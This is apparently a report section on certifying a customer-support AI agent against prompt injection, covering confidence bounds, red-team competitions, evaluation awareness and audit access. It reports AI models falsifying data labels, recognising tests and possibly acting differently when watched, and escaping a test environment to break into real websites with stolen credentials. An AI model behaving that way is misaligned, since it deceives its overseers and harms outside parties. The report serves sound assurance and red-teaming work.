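Lupo and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide failures, but reply that each failed risk stays visible as an exception and triggers mandatory repairs. This works for a manager who reads the exceptions, but a shop comparing products may see only the word "Green".

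Lupo and colleagues also compared their framework with 13 others on a scale they had designed, and found only their own ready for continuous assurance. They acknowledge the possible bias. ETSI's specification was not among the 13, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two methods is better. Both methods depend on the quality of the evidence, and Lupo and colleagues explicitly leave the reliability of the testing tools outside their framework.

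A combined score helps a company that runs hundreds of agents decide which one to fix first, but it is a poor basis for a certificate. ETSI requires the conformity status to change when results miss their predefined values, which suits the support agent better. The vendor should report the refund limit and the attack success rate separately, and a failure on either should fail the agent.

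## Testing behaviour that varies from run to run

The support agent can refuse a malicious message the first time an assessor sends it and issue a refund the second time. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in a reply can lead to a different decision a few sentences later. The assessor could switch this randomness off, but would then be testing settings that customers don't use. Even then, small rounding differences between servers can change the output.

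A single pass is weak evidence when behaviour varies from run to run. If an attack works in one run out of ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing the agent resist. The tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The vendor's main claim, that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed, at 95% confidence, avoids this problem because it concerns a rate. The assessor has to work out how many attempts are enough to support it.

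### How many attempts are enough

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The agent resists a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and resists n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the assessor sees no successes, the upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below p = 0.001, the assessor needs 2,995 attempts without a success, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is about 2,994.2. For small values of p, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 100 attempts without a success would support only a claim that the rate is below 3%.

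The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still pass this test by luck 5% of the time.

If some attacks succeed, the assessor looks for the p at which the chance of seeing that many successes or fewer is 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies it to AI graders, includes a proof that the true rate lies at or below the bound with at least the stated confidence. One success raises the number of attempts needed to about 4,740:

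| Successful attacks allowed | Attempts needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.03% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 41% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 58% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 71% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 90% |

All four tests are equally likely to fail an agent exactly at the limit, but the larger tests are much more likely to pass a good agent. An agent that fails three times in 10,000 attempts is well within the limit, yet it would fail the smallest test more often than it would pass. A vendor that is confident in its agent should therefore pay for a test with more attempts.

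The assessor has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the assessor plans 2,995 attempts, sees one success and then continues to 4,740, hoping to see no more. An agent exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A test with no failures also doesn't show how far the agent's failure rate is below the limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample without failures gives a lower bound of zero, and that getting a higher one takes an enormous number of samples when failures are rare. An agent that gets through 2,995 attempts without failing might have a failure rate of one in 5,000 or one in a million.

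A small number of runs can miss a rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Apollo had run an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behaviour because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. But 100 runs of Astra would have had an 84% chance of showing no falsification. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which supports an upper bound of about 0.015% on its falsification rate under those instructions.

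### Errors made by the grader

With thousands of attempts, a program or another language model usually grades whether each attack succeeded. If the grader misses a fifth of successful attacks, a true success rate of 0.1% will appear as 0.08%. The equation for the zero-success test then becomes (1 − 0.8p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the test needs 3,744 attempts when p is 0.1%.

To measure how often the grader misses successful attacks, the assessor needs attacks known to have succeeded. One way to get them is to switch off the safeguards on a test copy of the agent and have people confirm 200 successes. If the grader catches 160 of these, its miss rate is about 20%, but the true rate could be higher because the sample is small. A cautious assessor would assume that the grader catches only 75% of successful attacks and run about 4,000 attempts.

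False alarms can also make the test unreliable. Suppose the grader wrongly reports a success in one harmless conversation out of 1,000. Over 2,995 attempts, a perfect agent would then fail the test 95% of the time. People should therefore review every reported success, which is practical because there should be few. They should also review a sample of the apparent passes.

The support agent needs two kinds of grader. A program can check the payment log for unauthorised refunds, but disclosures are harder to detect because another customer's address might appear in an unusual format. Dziemian and colleagues combined similar methods in Gray Swan's public competition. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. They based the passing threshold of 7 on experience with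 earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. They also counted about 204,000 unjudged attempts as unsuccessful when calculating success rates.

### Variants of one attack

The calculation so far assumes that the attempts are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same bound to test control software trained by trial and error, meets this condition by starting every trial from a newly drawn situation. The support agent's assessor should likewise start each attempt with a new conversation and a new customer account. If every attempt used the same account, the limit of two refunds a month would block later attacks that might have worked on a real customer's account.

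Reworded versions of an attack are not independent tests of how the agent handles attacks in general, because many of them will probably succeed or fail for the same reason. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical successful attacks spanning 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

Suppose the assessor tests 30 types of attack with 100 variants of each. The outcomes within a type have an assumed correlation of 0.1, where 0 would mean that variants of one type are no more alike than attacks of different types, and 1 that they always succeed or fail together. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent tests these are worth:

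3,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) = 3,000 / 10.9 ≈ 275

With 275 independent tests and no successes, the upper confidence bound is about 1.1%, eleven times the vendor's limit. Adding variants would barely lower the bound, because even a million variants of each of the 30 types would be equivalent to no more than 300 independent tests (the formula approaches 30 / 0.1). Looking for more types would help the assessor much more.

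The correlation is difficult to measure. A set of tests with no successes can't show whether successes cluster, so the assessor has to estimate the correlation from a weaker version of the agent, or assume a value and publish it. The result depends heavily on this choice. At a correlation of 0.01, the 3,000 tests would be equivalent to about 1,500 independent tests, and the bound would be 0.2%.

If the claim covers only these 30 types, and the assessor draws the variants at random, the simpler calculation still works for the average rate across the types. The correction matters when readers want to know about other types of attack, as a shop usually will. The certificate should therefore state the number of attack types as well as the number of attempts.

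### Passing by trying again

A vendor with an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If it takes a new test every month, its chance of passing at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A vendor that published only its best month could often advertise a passing result for an agent that doesn't meet the requirement.

The same thing happens if the vendor tests twelve versions of its system prompt in one afternoon and keeps the one that passes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the candidates (the Bonferroni correction). With twelve tests, the chance of a false pass in each would have to be at most 5% / 12, or about 0.42%. The support agent would then need 5,478 clean attempts per test instead of 2,995.

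The assessor can prevent selective reporting by registering each test before it begins and publishing every result, including those from tests the vendor abandoned. Readers could then see, for example, that an agent had passed once and failed eleven times.

Readers can't calculate a bound without the number of test items, and developers' own reports don't always give it. In Fortune (2026), two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the GPT-6 Astra system card omitted this number for one internal benchmark. The article also quotes them on AI companies that rerun evaluations under different conditions to raise their scores.

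### Attackers who adapt

Statistical bounds apply only to the attacks in the test, in the proportions the assessor used. Real attackers adapt to how the agent responds rather than sampling from the assessor's list.

The Gray Swan competition, held with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies, gives some idea of how much this matters. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The models were shown under random names, so their reputations couldn't affect which ones participants chose to attack.

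The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that attackers did not run out of ideas. A low average could also hide weaknesses in particular tasks. Attackers beat even Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all 13. The success rate rose from 8.5% in the competition to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5% to 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The models were the same, but the selection excluded attacks that had failed against every model.

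The reported 95% confidence interval for attacks on tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is narrower than the evidence justifies. An interval that narrow requires treating the attempts as nearly independent, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another.

The competition covered only single-turn attacks. An earlier Gray Swan challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), included attacks over several turns. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, which is close to what the shops fear.

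Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new public bug bounty for attacks on production agent systems. The bounty should produce more relevant evidence for buyers, because they use the complete product rather than a bare model.

Newer models are more robust, but their scores still depend on who attacks them. In OpenAI's own automated tests, 0.21% of indirect prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, its estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the 8.5% chance would mean an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's tests and six times the support agent's limit.

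A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 693 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A program could make that many attempts overnight unless the vendor limits how many conversations an account can start.

The assessor should therefore run two tests. The first uses a fixed set of attacks to measure a failure rate with a confidence bound, which shops can compare between versions. The second gives skilled people and automated attackers a stated budget, such as 200 hours, and lets them adapt to everything they see. This second test doesn't produce a bound on the failure rate, so the certificate can instead report the budget, the time to the first success and the number of distinct weaknesses found.

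### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. If it is more careful during tests, the measured success rate will be too low. It may instead be less careful because it thinks the refunds aren't real, which would make the rate too high.

AI companies have reported for some time that their models can recognise tests. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Willison (2025) noted that, later that month, Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of only three unusual scenarios, and the model had often said it was being tested.

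The rates in 2026 are much higher, although the tests differ. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model showed this awareness and Apollo had little time for testing. OpenAI writes that evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like evaluations it saw during training.

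OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and expects future versions to always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity as well as its writing, which requires white-box access. For Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because an assessor who knows only how often a model recognises a test can't correct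 the results for it.

Suppose the model recognises half of the 2,995 attacks as tests and resists all of those for that reason. Only about 1,500 attempts would then be evidence of how it treats real customers, and the upper confidence bound would double to 0.2%. The published figures come mostly from tests of deception and sabotage, so the share recognised as tests could be quite different for messages about a late parcel. But the assessor should measure that share before assuming it is small.

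Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not reliably measure how often it is aware of the test. Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might be less aware of the test, or might only be showing it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

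### Realistic tests, secret attacks and live traffic

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the model's rate after release. The new model showed about as many signs of test awareness as in live traffic, and far fewer than in traditional evaluations.

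The researchers checked the forecasts against what happened after the models' release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they compared the method with OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts where they could. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of these cases, while predictions based on the prompts were correct in 54%. The method was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the live environment well enough.

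Such errors are a concern for the support agent because it depends on its tools. The study also excluded conversations with file attachments, which could carry a hidden attack. Even realistic replays can look artificial when they involve tools. When OpenAI simulated coding work with GPT-6 Astra, the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although several different models had produced that traffic.

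The assessor can adapt the method by taking past conversations from cooperating shops, removing personal details and inserting attacks where a customer or outsider could have written them. The order numbers, prices and spelling mistakes should look normal. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but useful forecasts, which would help an assessor without access to private logs. But general chats contain few refund requests, so the support agent's vendor should have to provide real conversations.

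The rest of the product can detect a test too. If all the attacks come from one account, the vendor's input filter could treat that account more strictly, intentionally or not. The assessor should therefore run some attacks through ordinary-looking accounts that only the cooperating shop can identify as test accounts.

Keeping some attacks secret also matters because a vendor that sees the whole test set can train its filter on those exact messages and pass without getting better at resisting new ones. For this reason, OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model that it had not used to create training data. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of their attack texts from the public but gave each AI company the attacks on its own models. Sharing these attacks helps the companies fix weaknesses but makes the attacks less useful for testing later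 models.

For the support agent, the assessor could give the vendor half of the successful attacks to guide repairs and keep the rest for the next test. The assessor should also replace part of the test set each quarter. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

Finally, the assessor should compare the test results with live traffic. If the agent is at the limit, the assumed 5,000 attempts a month should produce about five successes. If the shops confirm twelve in one month, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance would be under 1%. The attackers may have found a new method, there may have been more attempts than assumed, or the agent may have behaved better in the test than it does with customers. The assessor should examine all twelve conversations and add any new attacks to the next test set.

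## Getting enough access to a system that cannot be fully inspected

An assessor with only a customer's account can send the support agent 2,995 attacks and calculate a bound on its failure rate. But the account won't show why the attacks failed, what text the supplier trained the model on, or even which model wrote the replies. To find out, the assessor needs access to parts of the system that customers never see.

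### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers all the weights and activations, as well as gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. It also lets the assessor retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Assessors usually want to interview staff as well.

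| Access | Security claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | How often a given set of attacks succeeds | That the model contains no trojan; which model version answered |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | How close the model came to obeying an attack it resisted | That the model would resist attacks optimised against its weights |
| Weights (white-box) | How the model resists attacks optimised against it; what it can do after some retraining | That nothing is hidden in it; that customers get these same weights |
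| Documents, code, data and staff (outside-the-box) | Who could alter the data, weights or instructions; whether staff followed the release procedure | How the finished model behaves under attack |

Grey-box access can mean far fewer test runs. A tester who sees the model's probabilities can often tell from a single run how close the agent came to issuing the refund, while a black-box tester has to repeat the attack many times.

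An assessor can have a model's complete weights and still lack important information. For example, the weights don't show who was able to edit the training data, so checking a claim about data poisoning also requires documents and interviews.

### Whether black-box access is enough

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems had mostly been black-box, and developers had reasons to keep them that way. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

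They argue that black-box testers have to guess which inputs matter, and so miss failures that ordinary test sets don't reveal, including backdoors (also called trojans). With gradients, an assessor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer. This is harder for text than for images, because a word can't change by a small amount, but researchers have used it to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They built the attacks on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then used them on the closed ones.

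Black-box access also hides which component stopped an attack. Suppose the support agent's input filter stops 95% of attacks, and 2% of those that get through succeed against the model. The overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, right at the vendor's limit. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter doesn't detect, the rate rises to 2%. An assessor who can switch the filter off will find this weakness by testing the model alone.

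The argument for access to a model's weights is weaker when the goal is to show that a system is vulnerable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best attacks on language models come from people writing prompts, which doesn't require access to the weights. Participants in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked all 13 models without that access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that claim is too strong because models now often recognise when they are being tested. The paper does not settle when assessors need more than black-box access.

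*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that query limits can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results. A developer can provide a version with the safeguards off and lift the query limit, which fixes both problems without revealing any weights.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on how much each kind of access helps. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three audit tasks, and varied the kind of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

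More queries and larger probes improved estimates of how differently a model treats two groups of people much more than access to the model's internals did. This difference in treatment is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. The same is probably true of an attack success rate for a fixed set of attacks, because it is also an average over outputs.

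In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe had access only to outputs, the score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to all the internal layers raised it by about 0.19 on average. These were tiny models with five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the result suggests that more queries can't always make up for missing access.

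The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. A probe given 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no activations (0.90). On average, each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the score. For this task, a developer could therefore give the assessor most of the benefit by sharing the activations of a single layer, without sharing its model's weights. The exception was Mistral, for which deeper layers kept improving the score.

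### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models. Audits at higher levels require more access and time, and rely less on what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What it can still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
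|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, plus word probabilities and a switch for the safety filters; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; systems nobody disclosed | Early to mid-2026 |
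| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

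Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They are very uncertain about the costs, and their dates for reaching the top two levels depend on significant investment. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most for buyers today. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's description of its own procedures. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. An auditor at AAL-2 would probably catch a careless company but might miss one determined to deceive them.

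The levels apply to a whole company because a good result for one product can mislead. A developer may run its public service securely but leave the servers that store its model weights poorly protected. An attacker who stole the weights could then use them without the service's safeguards.

In 2026 several developers began letting outside assessors into their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

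In the second case, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's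 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2. But its team is examining whether models try to subvert human control, while AAL-2 also covers a company's security practices. A vendor that rents a model from OpenAI will therefore learn little from the pilot about data poisoning or weight theft.

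### Why full access is not full inspection

Even an assessor who holds the weights, the code and the training data can't prove that a model contains no trojan. Tests are unlikely to include the input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and inspecting the weights helps little because that behaviour is spread across numbers the model also uses for everything else. In 2022, cryptographers proved that for some simple kinds of model, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover today's large language models, but it rules out a detection method that works for every model.

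Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model's internal numbers mean. Their tools can often show that a model represents a particular concept, such as whether a statement is true, and roughly where in the model it does so. The tools have also helped researchers find new ways to attack models. But Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis from simple tasks to a whole large model.

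An assessor can also attack the activations directly, without looking for a text that produces them. If a small change to the activations makes the support agent issue a refund, the harmful behaviour may be easy to elicit, and the assessor has a reason to investigate without having to guess the trigger. This method is still experimental, and an assessor who succeeds with it may not know whether any real message would have the same effect.

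An assessor can easily expect too much from such tools, as the lie detectors show. With the most training data and full access, the probes of Goyal and colleagues scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by changing its usual answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the first kind.

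Internal access can still make a difference. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to the model's public interface did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered, because the first team had both. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an assessor examining a commercial model doesn't know that.

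Interpretability tools therefore provide better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If they find a suspicious internal signal, the assessor can try to trigger the behaviour it suggests and confirm the problem. If they find nothing, the certificate can list the tools and the kinds of hidden behaviour they have detected in other models, but it shouldn't include a claim that this model has no hidden behaviour.

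### Granting access without giving away secrets

The simplest way to protect the weights is to have the assessor work in a secured room at the developer's office, on the developer's equipment, and take only approved notes home. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Assessors can follow up on unexpected questions best this way, because they can ask an engineer or request another log. They still have to trust that the systems they are shown are the ones the developer uses.

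A developer can give a remote assessor an interface that runs the assessor's programs on the model's weights and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. The assessor can first develop the programs on a mock model with the same structure. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, because some combinations of internal values would let the assessor reconstruct the weights.

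A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and whose memory it encrypts. Hardware attestation is the signed statement from the processor about which software is running there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) combines the two roughly as follows:

1. The enclave starts, and the processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
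2. The developer and the assessor compare the fingerprint with the version they agreed on and check the signature.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the assessor uploads the encrypted tests. Neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record that ties together the fingerprints of the model and the tests and the result.
5. When the model later serves customers, another enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the record and refuses to run if it doesn't. Each answer can come with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

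The last step addresses a problem that testing can't solve. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that attacking a model can reveal weaknesses but can't verify that the model being served is the expected version. A supplier could pass the audit with one model and quietly serve a cheaper one.

The enclave slowed Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 10% on typical language-model queries in 2024 benchmarks. There is less experience with real audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, by January 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried mutually protected tests in H100 enclaves only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. *Attestable Audits* also lets a developer test a compressed copy of the model and serve the full one. Readers of the audit then have to accept that the two behave alike, which may not be true for rare triggers.

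Enclaves replace trust in the supplier with trust in other parties and components. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists among these the quality of the enclave's design, up-to-date reference fingerprints and the chip maker's system for signing statements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds the cloud company, which has to protect the machines from physical tampering. A matching fingerprint shows only that customers are getting the audited model, so if that model contained a trojan, attestation would still succeed.

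Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of its weights and can then attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that a model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof is slow, however. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At one proof for each of the support agent's 1,000,000 monthly conversations, that would take up to 250,000 hours of computing a month, or about 340 machines running around the clock. For now the method suits occasional checks, though it may become practical for wider use as it gets faster.

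*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a method that needs less computation, which it calls commit-and-sample. The supplier commits to a record of its computations before it knows which ones the checker will pick. The checker then picks some at random and repeats them. If the supplier had used the wrong model for 1% of answers, checking 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. A supplier that cheated on one answer in 10,000 would probably go undetected. The checker also needs the real weights to repeat the computations, so this method works best when combined with an enclave or an on-site assessor.

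### Developers' objections

Developers fear that outsiders could steal the weights or help someone else do so. But on-site work, restricted interfaces and enclaves never give the assessor a readable copy of the weights to take away. Outside testing also carries security risks that don't depend on access to the weights. In one case that OpenAI described, testers told its models to attack a simulated target and told them they had no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the environment, and the target's invented name matched a real domain, so a model broke into a real website. The security firm Irregular found that the model had also used stolen credentials to operate the site. An assessor should have to show that its test environment is secure before it receives even black-box access to a capable model.

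Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor can't forget a training method after reading about it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions, along with background checks and keeping evaluators away from unrelated projects. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that a company's own staff may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

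Some of these precautions weaken the audit. An employee who watches the assessor work also sees the secret attacks, which the developer could then train its model to resist. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company can't observe. Companies can also call something secret because it is embarrassing. A person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. The contract should therefore define what counts as a secret and name who settles disputes.

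One objection is that giving assessors access takes money and engineers' time. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the developer would help, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Asking for less access would also help. If one layer of activations is nearly as useful as the whole model for a particular claim, the assessor has no good reason to insist on the weights. But a developer that refuses all internal access should not make claims that depend on it, such as a claim that outsiders have checked the model for trojans.

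### The access the support agent needs

The vendor can't give the assessor the model's weights, because the supplier holds them. But the vendor can give full access to everything it built itself, including most of the components that limit the damage from an attack.

| Part of the system | Access for the assessor | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, input filter, tool code, logs | Full, including source code and interviews with engineers | Checking the $200 cap and the limit on refunds without approval |
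| A test copy of the agent | Black-box, with no query limit, and with the filter both on and off | Measuring the attack success rate and finding out which component stops attacks |
| The supplier's model | Direct queries to the same dated version, with word probabilities if the supplier offers them | Checking that the agent uses the stated model |
| The supplier's training and hosting | Reports by the supplier's own assessors, with the level of access they had | Claims about poisoning, trojans and theft, which the vendor can only pass on |

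This is enough for the main claim, because the success rate of a defined set of attacks can be measured from the agent's outputs. The assessor can also use gradient-based attacks by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the agent, as researchers did with GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, recommends a similar combination for a fictional loan-approval system. The auditor reviews how the company develops, governs and monitors the system, and checks its outputs on difficult and varied inputs. The article is right that auditors can do useful work without seeing inside a model, but neither the review nor the testing would reveal a well-hidden trojan.

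The assessor can check the model's identity by sending the same 200 questions to the agent's model every day and comparing the pattern of answers with that of the certified version. Brundage and colleagues include such "statistical model signatures" at AAL-2. They would probably reveal that the supplier had switched to a smaller model, but could easily miss a slight retraining that changed the response to one phrase. Hardware attestation would detect both changes, so the vendor should ask for it in the supplier contract. If the supplier doesn't offer it, the certificate should state that the evidence for the model version is the supplier's statement and the daily comparison.

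A full AAL-1 audit of the supplier would be too expensive to justify for this one product. At the 0.1% limit, the shops lose at most $1,000 a month to unauthorised refunds, so the $300,000 for an audit would cover those losses for 25 years. The supplier should pay for the audit and share the results, because its thousands of customers all depend on the same model.

If the shops insisted on more, the vendor could switch to an open-weight model and run it in an enclave on rented servers. The assessor would then have white-box access, and customers could verify which model was answering them. But the vendor would become responsible for securing the hosting, and the new model might be easier to hijack. The assessor also still couldn't check the training data for poisoning unless the model's developer had published it.

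## Deciding which changes void a certificate

The vendor and the assessor need to agree, before the certificate takes effect, which changes require new evidence. The support agent's vendor releases a new version every two weeks, so the certificate would last two weeks at most if every change voided it. If no change did, the vendor could replace the model, the refund rules and the input filter and still display the certificate.

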